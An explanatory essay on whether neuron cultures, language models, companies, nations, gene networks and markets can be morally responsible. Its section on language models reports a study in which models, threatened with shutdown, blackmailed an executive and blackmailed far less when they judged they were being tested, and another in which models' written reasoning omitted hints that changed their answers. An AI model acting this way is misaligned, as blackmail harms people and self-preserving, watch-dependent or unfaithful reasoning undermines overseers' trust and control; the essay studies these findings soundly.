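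The definition is clear, but the term was an unfortunate choice for a title. Most readers will assume that something sentient can feel, and nothing in the Pong experiment tests for that. The ethicists Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue in *Playing Brains* that if the team's own assumptions are right, the design might risk creating artificial suffering. If the dish can suffer, it is a moral patient and its owners may have obligations to it, but it wouldn't follow that the dish has any obligations itself.

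### From Pong to Braille

Cortical Labs, the Australian company where Kagan works, has since built a computer around living neurons, the CL1. In early 2026 it released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the shooting game Doom. According to Tom's Hardware's *‘200,000 living human neurons’ on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*, an independent developer, Sean Cole, worked out how to turn the video feed into patterns of stimulation, and particular patterns of firing then make the player move or shoot. The neurons play better than a system that fires at random but often lose, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*. This was a company demonstration, and it would be useful to test how well the same software plays with the cells disconnected.

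Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, published a more careful test in *Cell Reports*. They used *organoids*, small balls of brain tissue, grown from mouse stem cells. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. After a run of worse-than-average attempts, an algorithm stimulated selected neurons. Jacobs, in *Lab-grown brain tissue successfully solves a classic AI training problem*, reports that organoids with this feedback balanced the pole proficiently in 46 per cent of test cycles, more than ten times the rate of those that received random stimulation or none. The improvement was gone after about 45 minutes of rest.

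Getting signals in and out of the cells remains difficult. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, had cultures navigate a simulated grid by following a smell-like signal. They tried about 1,300 ways of setting up the signals, over 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently led to learning. With these settings, the cultures did better than a standard machine-learning program given the same amount of practice. Some settings would probably look good by luck in such a large search, so it matters whether the 12 keep working in new cultures.

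*Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, October 2026) reports that human organoids processed touch signals from Braille characters with up to 83 per cent accuracy. *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026) says that three organoids together did significantly better than one, and that the scientists aren't sure why. "Reading" here means telling characters apart without knowing what they stand for.

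### Why nobody blames the dish

Suppose someone connects the DishBrain culture to a bank's computer, so that activity in one region transfers a client's money and activity in the other leaves it in the account. Whenever the money isn't transferred, the cells receive four seconds of electrical noise. If they learned as they did in Pong, they would soon be emptying accounts. The client would have good reason to be angry with the person who set this up, but not with the cells.

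The culture does respond to something, since it would stop taking the money if the noise came after a transfer instead. But the client's illness could never make a difference to it. If he pleaded for his savings and someone converted his plea into pulses, the cells would receive the pulses but not their meaning. Fischer and Ravizza require a responsible agent to recognise at least some moral reasons, and the culture recognises none. The same is true when the cells play Doom. If the pulses came from a camera on a real gun, and the people in front of it produced the same patterns as the game's monsters, the cells could not tell them apart.

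So living human neurons aren't enough for responsibility, even when they learn from the results of what they do. The cultures also have the electrochemical signals that Block thinks computers lack, and the metabolism that Seth emphasises. This is consistent with both views, which hold at most that such things are necessary for consciousness. In Technology Networks' *Brain Organoids Can Be Trained To Solve a Goal-Directed Task*, Keith Hengen, a biologist who took no part in the Santa Cruz study, lists things that organoids lack, including sensory experience, a body to keep alive and goals to pursue.

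More neurons alone would not make the dish blameworthy. A human brain has about a hundred thousand times as many, but a hundred thousand unconnected dishes playing Pong would be no more to blame than one. The extra neurons would have to form something like a brain, with memories, senses and an idea of other people, so the difference would come from their organisation, as the forum poster thought.

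### How a language model is connected

Language models also consist of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on neurons. A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers, one for each token, and passes them through a fixed series of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96. In each layer, a process called *attention* lets every token's list draw on those of earlier tokens, and a further calculation then transforms the result. Nothing travels from a later layer back to an earlier one. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the layers again. (In practice, the computer saves and reuses much of the earlier work.)

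Suppose Ruth's client asks a model whether a bookkeeper may borrow his money without telling him. If the model begins with "No", that word is part of its input when it writes the explanation. Many newer models write long notes before they answer, so an objection in the fifth line can change the conclusion in the fiftieth. This is a kind of loop, but only the chosen tokens carry information from the last layer back to the first. A brain's loops are much more direct. For example, signals from areas that recognise objects return within a fraction of a second to areas that process edges and colours.

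Learning differs too. Ruth's synapses change while she works, whereas a model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training. What a model picks up during a conversation is in the text, and is lost unless someone saves that text.

It is hard to say what this means for blame. Integrated information theory gives every feedforward network a score of zero, but it applies to the physical machine, so the program's layout wouldn't determine the score even under that theory. The unfolded version of Ruth's brain also had no loops, yet it could respond to reasons for as long as it ran.

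### Two tests for being an agent

The most generous well-known test comes from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count something as an agent if it meets three criteria:

- *Interactivity*: it and its environment act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: it can change its own state without an outside prompt.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

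On their view, an agent is a moral agent if it can do moral good or evil, even if it has no mind. They apply the criteria at a "level of abstraction", a choice of which features to observe. One of their examples is a machine made of matchboxes and beads that learns to play noughts and crosses. Someone who sees only its moves will think it adapts, while someone who can see the procedure for adding and removing beads will think it follows one rule throughout.

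A language model is interactive, and it has some autonomy if it is left running on a long task. Its answers change with the conversation but its connection strengths are fixed, so whether it is adaptable depends on which one considers. The dish does better on all three criteria because it exchanges signals with the game, fires spontaneously, and learns. By this standard, it would be a moral agent if it were connected to the bank's computer.

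For Floridi and Sanders, a mindless program can be a moral agent without being open to blame. They separate *accountability*, meaning being the source of some good or evil, from responsibility, which they don't extend to mindless agents. They suggest that people could deal with harmful programs by modifying, isolating or deleting them. One can agree with all of this and still regard it as a theory of dangerous machinery. It fits what P. F. Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we see someone as a problem to be managed rather than a person to be blamed.

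Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, want a test that looks inside. They point out that behaviour can mislead, and that a good poker player may lose all evening through bad luck. They sort systems into three classes by what they do to the information they receive:

- *Class I* systems have no memory. A simple thermostat reacts to the present temperature and nothing else.
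- *Class II* systems have a memory but treat information in a fixed way. An example is the *memristor*, an electronic component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it.
- *Class III* systems change how they treat information as a result of their own activity.

Leaving out random noise, the simplest Class III system follows two equations:

Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ]

Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ)

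Here I is the input, R is the response, and T is how the system turns the input into the response. In the second equation, each response helps determine how the system will treat the next input. Kagan and colleagues think that only Class III systems can be agents, though belonging to this class isn't enough. They put biological neural networks in it, so the dish presumably qualifies. But the class also includes a memristor they simulated, which slowly adjusts its own sensitivity, and nobody would hold a memristor responsible for what it does. They also say that even this kind of agency doesn't necessarily give a system moral status.

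It isn't obvious which class a language model belongs to. Its fixed connection strengths suggest Class II. But each token it writes affects how it treats whatever comes next, and Kagan and colleagues put recurrent artificial networks, whose connection strengths may also be fixed while they run, in Class III. However, the rule G in the second equation never changes, so we could count T as part of the system's memory and describe the same system as Class II. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on an observer's point of view, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system. But their line between Class II and Class III seems to depend on how one chooses to describe a system, much as the matchbox machine's adaptability does.

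### Moral reasons or wording?

For responsibility, it matters more whether a model can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, argues that language models can do this to some extent. Porter follows Daniel Dennett's view that free will is largely the ability to respond to reasons, and so doesn't think a program lacks moral agency just because its output is determined. To remove chance, Porter used a setting at which a model should always give the same answer to the same text. Porter then presented moral dilemmas, added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure, and took the resulting changes in its answers as evidence of limited moral agency.

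Porter is right that determinism alone is no excuse, as the emulated Ruth's case suggested. But the test is too easy to pass. Porter says the hypothesis would be false if the model's decisions stayed the same, so almost any change seems to count in its favour. Someone who gives up a correct moral judgement under pressure from others has responded to something, but perhaps not to a moral reason. Porter also says that the models lack consciousness but experience psychological discomfort when they notice an inconsistency, and it is hard to see how both could be true.

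A better test would change the wording of a question but keep the reasons the same. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). They gave several models realistic dilemmas and compared their answers with those of people in the United States. In the first study, with 22 dilemmas and 285 people, the models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They were also more likely to recommend doing nothing when a moral rule conflicted with the better outcome.

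In the second study, with 474 people, the researchers varied whether "yes" meant acting or not acting. Most models tended to answer "no" either way, so their advice flipped with the phrasing of the question. The people didn't show this bias. The models showed it again on everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum. It probably came from the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot.

The models' bias towards "no" seems to count against them, because whether a question ends in "should I do it?" or "should I refrain?" has no moral significance. In this respect they resemble the thief who would leave the coat alone only if the shopkeeper wore a green hat. But the bias doesn't mean that reasons have no influence on them. In other experiments, irrelevant wording affects people too, and nobody concludes that people can't be blamed for what they do.

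Giving advice also differs from acting. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several companies in invented workplaces. In one scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. Models sometimes wrote in their notes that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway, which is roughly how Ruth behaves when she steals.

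In a variation, Anthropic asked the model to consider whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, but in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded it was in a test. This is a little like telling Ruth about the auditor, in that the model may have behaved better because it thought it was being watched. But a person who knows a scenario is invented has no need to blackmail anyone, because there is no real threat. The runs were also grouped by what the model itself concluded, so something else may explain the gap. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and these numbers may not hold for their successors.

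Operators could learn more by testing a model as they tested the emulated Ruth. Suppose it manages a client's account and has instructions to maximise the firm's fees. In a thousand runs, the client writes that he needs his savings for an operation. In another thousand, the same email says "a speedboat" instead of "an operation". In a third thousand, he explains his need for the operation in completely different words. A model that responds to the reason should treat the first and third emails alike and the second differently. If it does so with many unfamiliar reasons, in its actions as well as its recommendations, it will be hard to insist that it responds only to wording.

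### Borrowed judgement

Some philosophers would still not hold such a model responsible. In *The moral decision machine* (2024), Zacharus Gudmunsen describes an artificial agent that he thinks responds to moral reasons as competently as people do. This answers those who say that no machine could. But the agent does so only by deferring to others' moral judgements, and Gudmunsen thinks there are good reasons to doubt that a responsible agent could work like this. His deeper worry is that artificial agents can't be authentic.

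Language models are open to the same suspicion. They learn from what people have written, and during later training developers reward the answers they prefer. Children also get their first moral opinions from other people, and many adults never examine theirs, but a person can come to see that a rule she learned at home is cruel and give it up against the wishes of those who taught it. A model can also write an excellent criticism of a rule, but it is unclear whether it could hold that criticism as its own view, particularly if the next conversation begins with the same fixed connection strengths. A copy of Ruth's brain would not have this problem, because it would start with convictions that she had already tested against her own life.

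Semler, who has language models particularly in mind, argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle but that existing ones aren't. The first reason is that they have no mental states and so can't act intentionally. Semler maintains that present systems have no beliefs on either of the two main views of what a belief is. Interpretivists think, roughly, that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Representationalists require inner states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. If Semler is right, nobody meant to blackmail the executive.

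I would not rest the case on this objection alone. An interpretivist could say that the easiest way to predict the blackmailing model is to suppose it wants to keep running and believes the executive fears exposure. But its behaviour in other conversations may not fit that description, and wants that change completely with the opening instructions probably do not amount to a character.

Semler's second objection is that existing systems have only minimal moral competence, because they lack moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons. Understanding is the harder of the two to judge, since a model can explain why theft is wrong and apply the explanation to a new case, yet its explanation may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the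 hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. A good explanation from a model is therefore weak evidence that the reasons in it influenced what the model did. This doesn't prove that models understand nothing, since people also invent reasons after the fact.

Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for their acts, and thinks present systems are neither. If a hospital lets such a system decide which patient gets a bed, Semler thinks the hospital acts wrongly even if the system chooses well, because a decision that someone should have made as a moral agent becomes mere behaviour.

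Semler submitted the thesis in January 2025, and its conclusion about existing systems may not hold as those systems change. For now, public bodies seem to hold the people who run the models answerable, rather than the models. When AI agents did harm in 2026, an Australian parliamentary hearing in October called the company to answer for it.

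## Companies and nations as networks that act

The Australian hearing called a company to answer, and nobody found that strange. Courts convict companies of crimes, and people say a bank lied to its customers or one country wronged another. Companies and countries are networks of people who send one another messages, so people already blame some networks that aren't brains. The poster in *Morality and Networks* approved of blaming such networks, and thought a society of saints could do wrong even if none of the saints did.

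If companies really are responsible for what they do, then responsibility doesn't require a brain-like network, unless a company resembles a brain in whatever respect matters. But people may not mean it literally when they call a company responsible, just as they don't when they say a printer hates them.

### Three directors and a heater

The best-known defence of the view that groups can literally be agents is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit count something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, and states that motivate it, such as desires, and can process and act on both. This definition is functional and doesn't mention neurons. They think that companies, trade unions, governments, political parties, churches and universities can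 satisfy it.

A puzzle called the *discursive dilemma* shows that a company's "beliefs" can't always be whatever most of its directors believe. Suppose three directors have to decide whether their new heaters will be safe. They agree that the heaters will be safe if and only if the design is safe and the factory can build it correctly.

| Director | Is the design safe? | Can the factory build it correctly? | Will the heaters be safe? |
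|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the company goes by the last column, it won't sell the heaters, but it can't explain why, because most directors think the design is fine and most think the factory is too. If it votes only on the first two questions and draws its conclusion from the results, its position is consistent, but it judges the heaters safe and sells them even though two of its three directors think they are dangerous.

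The directors might also vote on a third question, such as whether customers will install the heaters properly. If each director answers "no" to a different question, every question passes by two votes to one. The company then declares the heaters safe even though all three directors believe they aren't.

In 2002, List and Pettit proved that other voting rules can't avoid the problem either. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each voter, treats all voters alike, and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. To stay consistent, a group must therefore sometimes answer a question in a way that doesn't follow from its members' views on that question.

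This shows that a company's judgement can differ from its members' judgements, but not that the company is an agent. A board that voted once and then disbanded would have produced an odd result without being an agent. List and Pettit's definition requires the company to keep using its judgements. For example, if customers start reporting fires, it has to give up its view of the design, the factory or the customers, and stop selling the heaters.

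### A ferry with its doors open

List and Pettit say that an agent is responsible for a choice if three conditions hold:

- The choice is morally significant, because the agent could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
- The agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options morally.
- The agent has the control it needs to choose between them.

On 6 March 1987, the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have checked that they were closed had left the car deck. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut because nobody had told him otherwise.

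The official inquiry, led by the judge Barry Sheen, blamed individuals but also examined the company that ran the ship. Another of the company's ferries had sailed from Dover with open doors in 1983, again because the man responsible for closing them was asleep. Captains later asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and managers on shore dismissed the idea with jokes. Sheen found that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

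The choice of whether to fit the lights was morally significant because passengers' lives depended on it. The company could judge the options, since it had its captains' warnings and managers to assess them. It also controlled the lights, and fitted them to its other ships within days of the disaster. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, this is good evidence that the company could react to a strong enough reason.

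Control is still the most disputed condition, because whenever a company does something, some person does it, which may seem to leave the company with no control. List and Pettit compare this to water boiling in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. A particular molecule cracks the glass, but the temperature explains why some molecule was almost bound to. Similarly, the sleeping crewman explains why the *Herald* sailed with open doors that evening, while the company's way of working explains why one of its ferries was likely to do so eventually. The comparison is limited, because nobody blames the temperature. A company is a better target for blame only because it can also consider whether what it is doing is wrong.

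When the company stood trial for manslaughter in 1990, the judge stopped the case. Under English law at the time, prosecutors had to prove the crime against one person senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind", and they couldn't add together the failings of several people. Parliament changed this in 2007. A company can now be guilty if the way it organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of its duty of care, and if its senior managers played a substantial part in the breach.

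### Does a company have to feel anything?

Most people who hold companies responsible don't suppose that companies feel anything. Kendy Hess argues in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?* (2018) that companies can be moral agents without phenomenal consciousness, even on Kant's demanding view of morality. Kant held that people should act only on principles that everyone could act on, and should never treat anyone merely as a means. Hess considers three increasingly strict accounts of the abilities a Kantian moral agent needs, and argues that companies can have them all.

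At the lowest level, an agent acts on principles of this kind. A building firm might be tempted to promise completion dates it can't meet. Its managers can work out that such promises would be worthless if every builder made them, and the firm can refuse to make them.

The next version requires agents to give themselves these principles and to act out of respect for morality. A firm might do this by making its own rule to give honest dates, and keeping to it in a year when lying would be profitable and inspectors would be unlikely to notice. The strictest version adds that agents must draw on what empathy reveals, as far as morality requires it. For example, a site manager may be upset to find a family living in a caravan beside their unfinished house. When she reports this, the firm can move their house to the top of its list.

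In that example, the site manager does feel something. Firms therefore differ from the unfeeling Ruth, who had only her memories of feeling to rely on. A firm contains conscious people throughout, so if it is a moral agent, this shows at most that an agent needs no feelings beyond those of its parts. It doesn't show that a network with no feeling anywhere in it could be a moral agent.

### The case for blaming only people

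Others think that only a company's members can be guilty, and that "the company is to blame" is shorthand for "some people in the company are to blame". *Corporate social responsibility and the supposed moral agency of corporations* argues that it is a mistake to think of corporations as moral agents, or even to treat them as such. It attributes the weakness of corporate social responsibility, the movement that urges firms to take on moral duties, to this mistake, and suggests pursuing the same aims through politics instead. Regulating firms makes more sense than appealing to their conscience if they can't have one.

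Caulfield and Laufer (2019) complain that defenders of corporate moral agency too often rely on fictions, poor analogies and "obvious instrumentalism", treating the idea as little more than a means to an end. This is a fair warning about List and Pettit's worry that if only individuals were responsible, people could set up organisations in which harm happened and nobody was to blame. That would be a good reason to *treat* companies as responsible, but it doesn't show that they are. Bernáth made the same objection about unconscious machines.

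Much of the blame in the ferry case can go to individuals, starting with the managers who laughed at a sensible request. Punishing the company also hurts shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with the doors.

The heater case is harder because Ben and Cara each believed that the heaters would be dangerous. Although they answered honestly, they could have refused to go along with the sale, so perhaps they are to blame after all. In a larger firm, though, engineers might judge the design, factory managers might judge the production line, and the firm might combine their answers using a rule written by people who retired years ago. Each person answers one question carefully, but nobody considers whether the heaters are dangerous. A heater could then burn down a house without anyone at the firm having believed that the heaters were dangerous.

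Unlike a lightning strike, the firm can respond to criticism. The owner can write to explain what the firm's rule led to, and the firm can investigate, accept that the rule was reckless, replace it and apologise, or it can ignore her and carry on. Someone who blames only people can consistently say that the fire was nobody's fault and that the firm merely has to pay for the damage, but this view gives too little weight to the firm's ability to respond. Whether the firm was to blame for the first fire depends on whether it could have noticed the problem earlier. If it ignores her letter and another house burns down, she has good reason to resent the firm itself, even if every employee who handled the letter followed the procedure.

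Hakli and Mäkelä would excuse robots because other people design them and give them their aims. Other people also design companies and give them their aims, but this excuse is weaker for a company because its members can usually rewrite its rules, and over the years they may replace everything the founders chose. If the founders had made the rules impossible to change, the company would have a better excuse, and its victims could blame the founders.

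Holding a company responsible doesn't excuse its members, any more than a second burglar reduces the guilt of the first. It also doesn't automatically give the company a right to life. A company could owe its customers the truth without being a moral patient, something that counts morally for its own sake, though a few philosophers, including Kenneth Silver, argue that corporations might be moral patients too.

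### A nation that imitates a brain

A company acts without being organised like a brain. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block imagined a nation organised exactly like one. Everyone in China, then about a billion people, gets a two-way radio that links them to one another and to an artificial body. Each person follows simple instructions about which signals to send in response to those they receive. Together they do what someone's brain does for an hour. Block thought it absurd that this system would have experiences of its own, and concluded that functionalism must be leaving something out.

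Each person would have to do the work of about 86 neurons, far faster than anyone can press a button. But suppose they manage to imitate Ruth's brain, and the artificial body uses a computer to steal a client's money. The people with the radios are not thieves, because they only followed instructions about signals and may not know what the body is doing. It would be just as wrong to accuse China, whose government makes its decisions differently and doesn't know about the client. If anything is to blame, it is the system that deliberates as Ruth does and would not have taken the money if someone had mentioned an auditor.

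The same billion people could belong to two agents at once, one organised like Ruth's brain and the other through ministries, committees and courts. A nation can act without imitating a brain, and if it did imitate one, the resulting acts would not be the nation's.

Block relied on the idea that a group of people could not be conscious because that would be absurd. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists, who think that consciousness depends only on how matter is organised, should accept a very similar possibility. He begins with two imaginary species. The supersquids of Sirius have brains spread through a thousand tentacles, which they can detach and send across the sea, keeping in contact by light signals. The antheads of Antares look like woolly mammoths, and their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead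 of neurons. Both species talk, make friends and discuss philosophy. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be mere prejudice to deny them consciousness because their parts are separate or are animals.

Most materialists also think that rabbits are conscious, so on their view consciousness doesn't require much intelligence. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has what materialists usually look for in a conscious being, and more of it than a rabbit has. It pursues goals, responds to threats, and monitors itself through bodies such as the Census Bureau. Its army moves around a mountain without crashing into it.

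He also compares the amount of information that passes between the parts. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, whose eyes each contain about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. Much of what these people see is the result of what other people have done. If we count just one three-hundredth of this stimulation as communication between people, the number of connections is

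(3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸) / 300 = 10¹⁴.

The exact match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on the fraction chosen and because seeing a lamp post that somebody put up is hardly like receiving a message. But Schwitzgebel puts more weight on what the nation does with its information than on the quantity. He acknowledges that a huge download would transfer plenty of information without being conscious.

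### Replies to Schwitzgebel

The simplest way to avoid this conclusion is to say that one conscious being can't be made of others. Hilary Putnam built such a rule into his account of pain to exclude swarms of bees, but gave no argument for it. Block objected that, under this rule, a person would stop being conscious if tiny conscious creatures moved into his brain and took over the work of the neurons, even though he would go on saying that he was conscious.

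Similarly, under integrated information theory, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a large and complicated enough election could make a nation more integrated than any voter's brain. One more ballot would then make all the voters lose consciousness, without anyone noticing.

François Kammerer proposes a narrower rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). It denies consciousness to a group only if the group's conscious members stand in a particular functional relation to the whole, so it needn't exclude every being with conscious parts. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that he doubts the rule excludes all existing groups. He also thinks the rule is ad hoc, and finds it odd that a group's consciousness should depend on details of its members' inner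 workings.

A more interesting difference, which Chalmers suggested but didn't endorse, is that the nation's intelligence comes mostly from its citizens' intelligence and only a little from how they are connected. An anthead with two intelligent creatures inside, who talked to each other and steered it, would probably not have a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that the United States has hundreds of millions of people in constant communication, and that in global workspace theory, too, specialised subsystems do most of the mind's work.

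This reply keeps the possibility open, but Chalmers's suggestion still seems a good reason to doubt it. When Congress debates a war, nearly all the understanding belongs to the individuals in the room. Andy Clark has proposed another requirement, that the parts of a conscious system must exchange a great deal of information in very close synchrony, which happens in brains but not in nations. Schwitzgebel objects that this is unfair to possible aliens who think slowly. He may be right, but nobody knows whether such aliens would be conscious, so the example is weak evidence against Clark.

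Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has shown that the United States is conscious, set materialists a challenge, or given people a reason to distrust theories that try to cover every possible mind. The answer matters less for responsibility than one might expect, because his standard for consciousness is one that a rabbit meets, and people don't hold rabbits morally responsible. If the United States has feelings, breaking it up might harm it, which would make it a moral patient. But critics can say that it was wrong to start a war without settling whether it is conscious, as long as they think it had institutions through which it could consider objections and reverse its decision.

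### Genes and prices that learn

The forum poster traced understanding to a network that strengthens and weakens its connections as it responds to the world. Some networks that are neither brains nor companies also do this, such as the network of genes that controls how an animal develops. Many genes code for proteins that switch other genes on or off, and mutations can strengthen or weaken these effects.

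*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) draws on formal results that connect evolution with learning theory, which explains how small adjustments can store past experience and use it to guide later behaviour. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) sums up the idea as "Gene networks evolve like neural networks learn". Natural selection changes the connections between genes in the direction that increases fitness, much as a neural network's connections change in the direction that brings more reward.

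An example with two genes shows why. Let s₁ and s₂ be +1 if the corresponding gene is on and −1 if it is off, and suppose gene 1 pushes gene 2 towards the state w × s₁, where w is the strength of the connection.

- If animals do best with both genes on, a mutation that increases w helps, because it pushes gene 2 towards +1.
- If they do best with both off, a higher w helps again, because w × (−1) pushes gene 2 towards −1.
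- If they do best with one on and the other off, a lower w helps.

So selection tends to change w in the direction of s₁ × s₂. This is also *Hebb's rule*, a simple account of learning in brains, in which the connection between two neurons grows stronger when they are active together.

Suppose gene 1 lengthens an animal's front legs and gene 2 its back legs. If long legs are an advantage in some periods and short legs in others, but mismatched legs never are, selection will strengthen the connection between the two genes. A single mutation that switches gene 1 will then tend to change all four legs together. The species has in a sense stored the fact that legs should match, so new variants are more likely to be useful. This requires no foresight, since the stored pattern comes entirely from past selection.

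Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, argue that a network can adapt without natural selection if its connections give way slightly under stress and it is disturbed occasionally. Such a network can store several patterns, recall them and generalise from them. If they are right, such learning needs neither a brain nor any reward.

Markets can learn too. In a simple betting market, Ana and Ben each have £50. Ana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and Ben thinks 40 per cent. If both bet to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the market price settles at the average of their estimates, weighted by wealth, which is 60 per cent. If it rains, Ana's wealth becomes 50 × 0.8/0.6, or about £67, and Ben's falls to about £33. If neither changes their mind, the next price is about 67 per cent. The better forecaster now has more influence on the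 price, much as a useful connection in a network is strengthened, although neither Ana nor Ben has learned anything.

### Giving a reason and getting an answer

Evolution and markets can learn, but nobody can reason with them. The larvae of some wasps eat caterpillars alive, and arguing that this is cruel can't change how natural selection works. In a famine, grain may leave a district where people are starving for one where people can pay more, because hungry families without money don't affect the price.

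A market responds to moral reasons only through their effect on what people buy. If shoppers boycott a farm because it mistreats its hens, the price of its eggs may fall, but it would fall just as far if they stopped buying because of a false rumour about the taste. A ferry company is different, because when a captain writes to its managers that passengers may drown, they can consider whether that is true, decide what the company should do about it, and write back.

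The connections between people do not by themselves explain whether a group can respond to a plea. Suppose 300 grain merchants are all linked by telephone. On Monday, each of them trades for himself. If the starving district calls, one merchant may take pity and send a sack, but the market as a whole has no way to answer. On Tuesday, the same merchants, using the same lines, agree to act as a cooperative. Any member can propose a reason for sending grain somewhere, the members vote on whether the reason is true and how much it matters, and the result binds them all. The cooperative can consider the district's plea, answer it, and send the grain there.

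The network's topology and statistics such as small-worldness are the same on both days, so they cannot be what makes the cooperative a candidate for blame. The rules about what the merchants do with one another's messages changed. Those rules are part of the group's organisation in a broad sense, and they matter because of what they allow the group to do.

The same test can count against holding a company responsible. If a ferry company's managers reported only costs to its directors, and the directors had no other information to act on, a captain's warning would affect the company only through its costs, much as a boycott affects a market. The passengers would then have less reason to blame the company than if its directors could consider the warning itself, and more reason to blame whoever set up the company that way.
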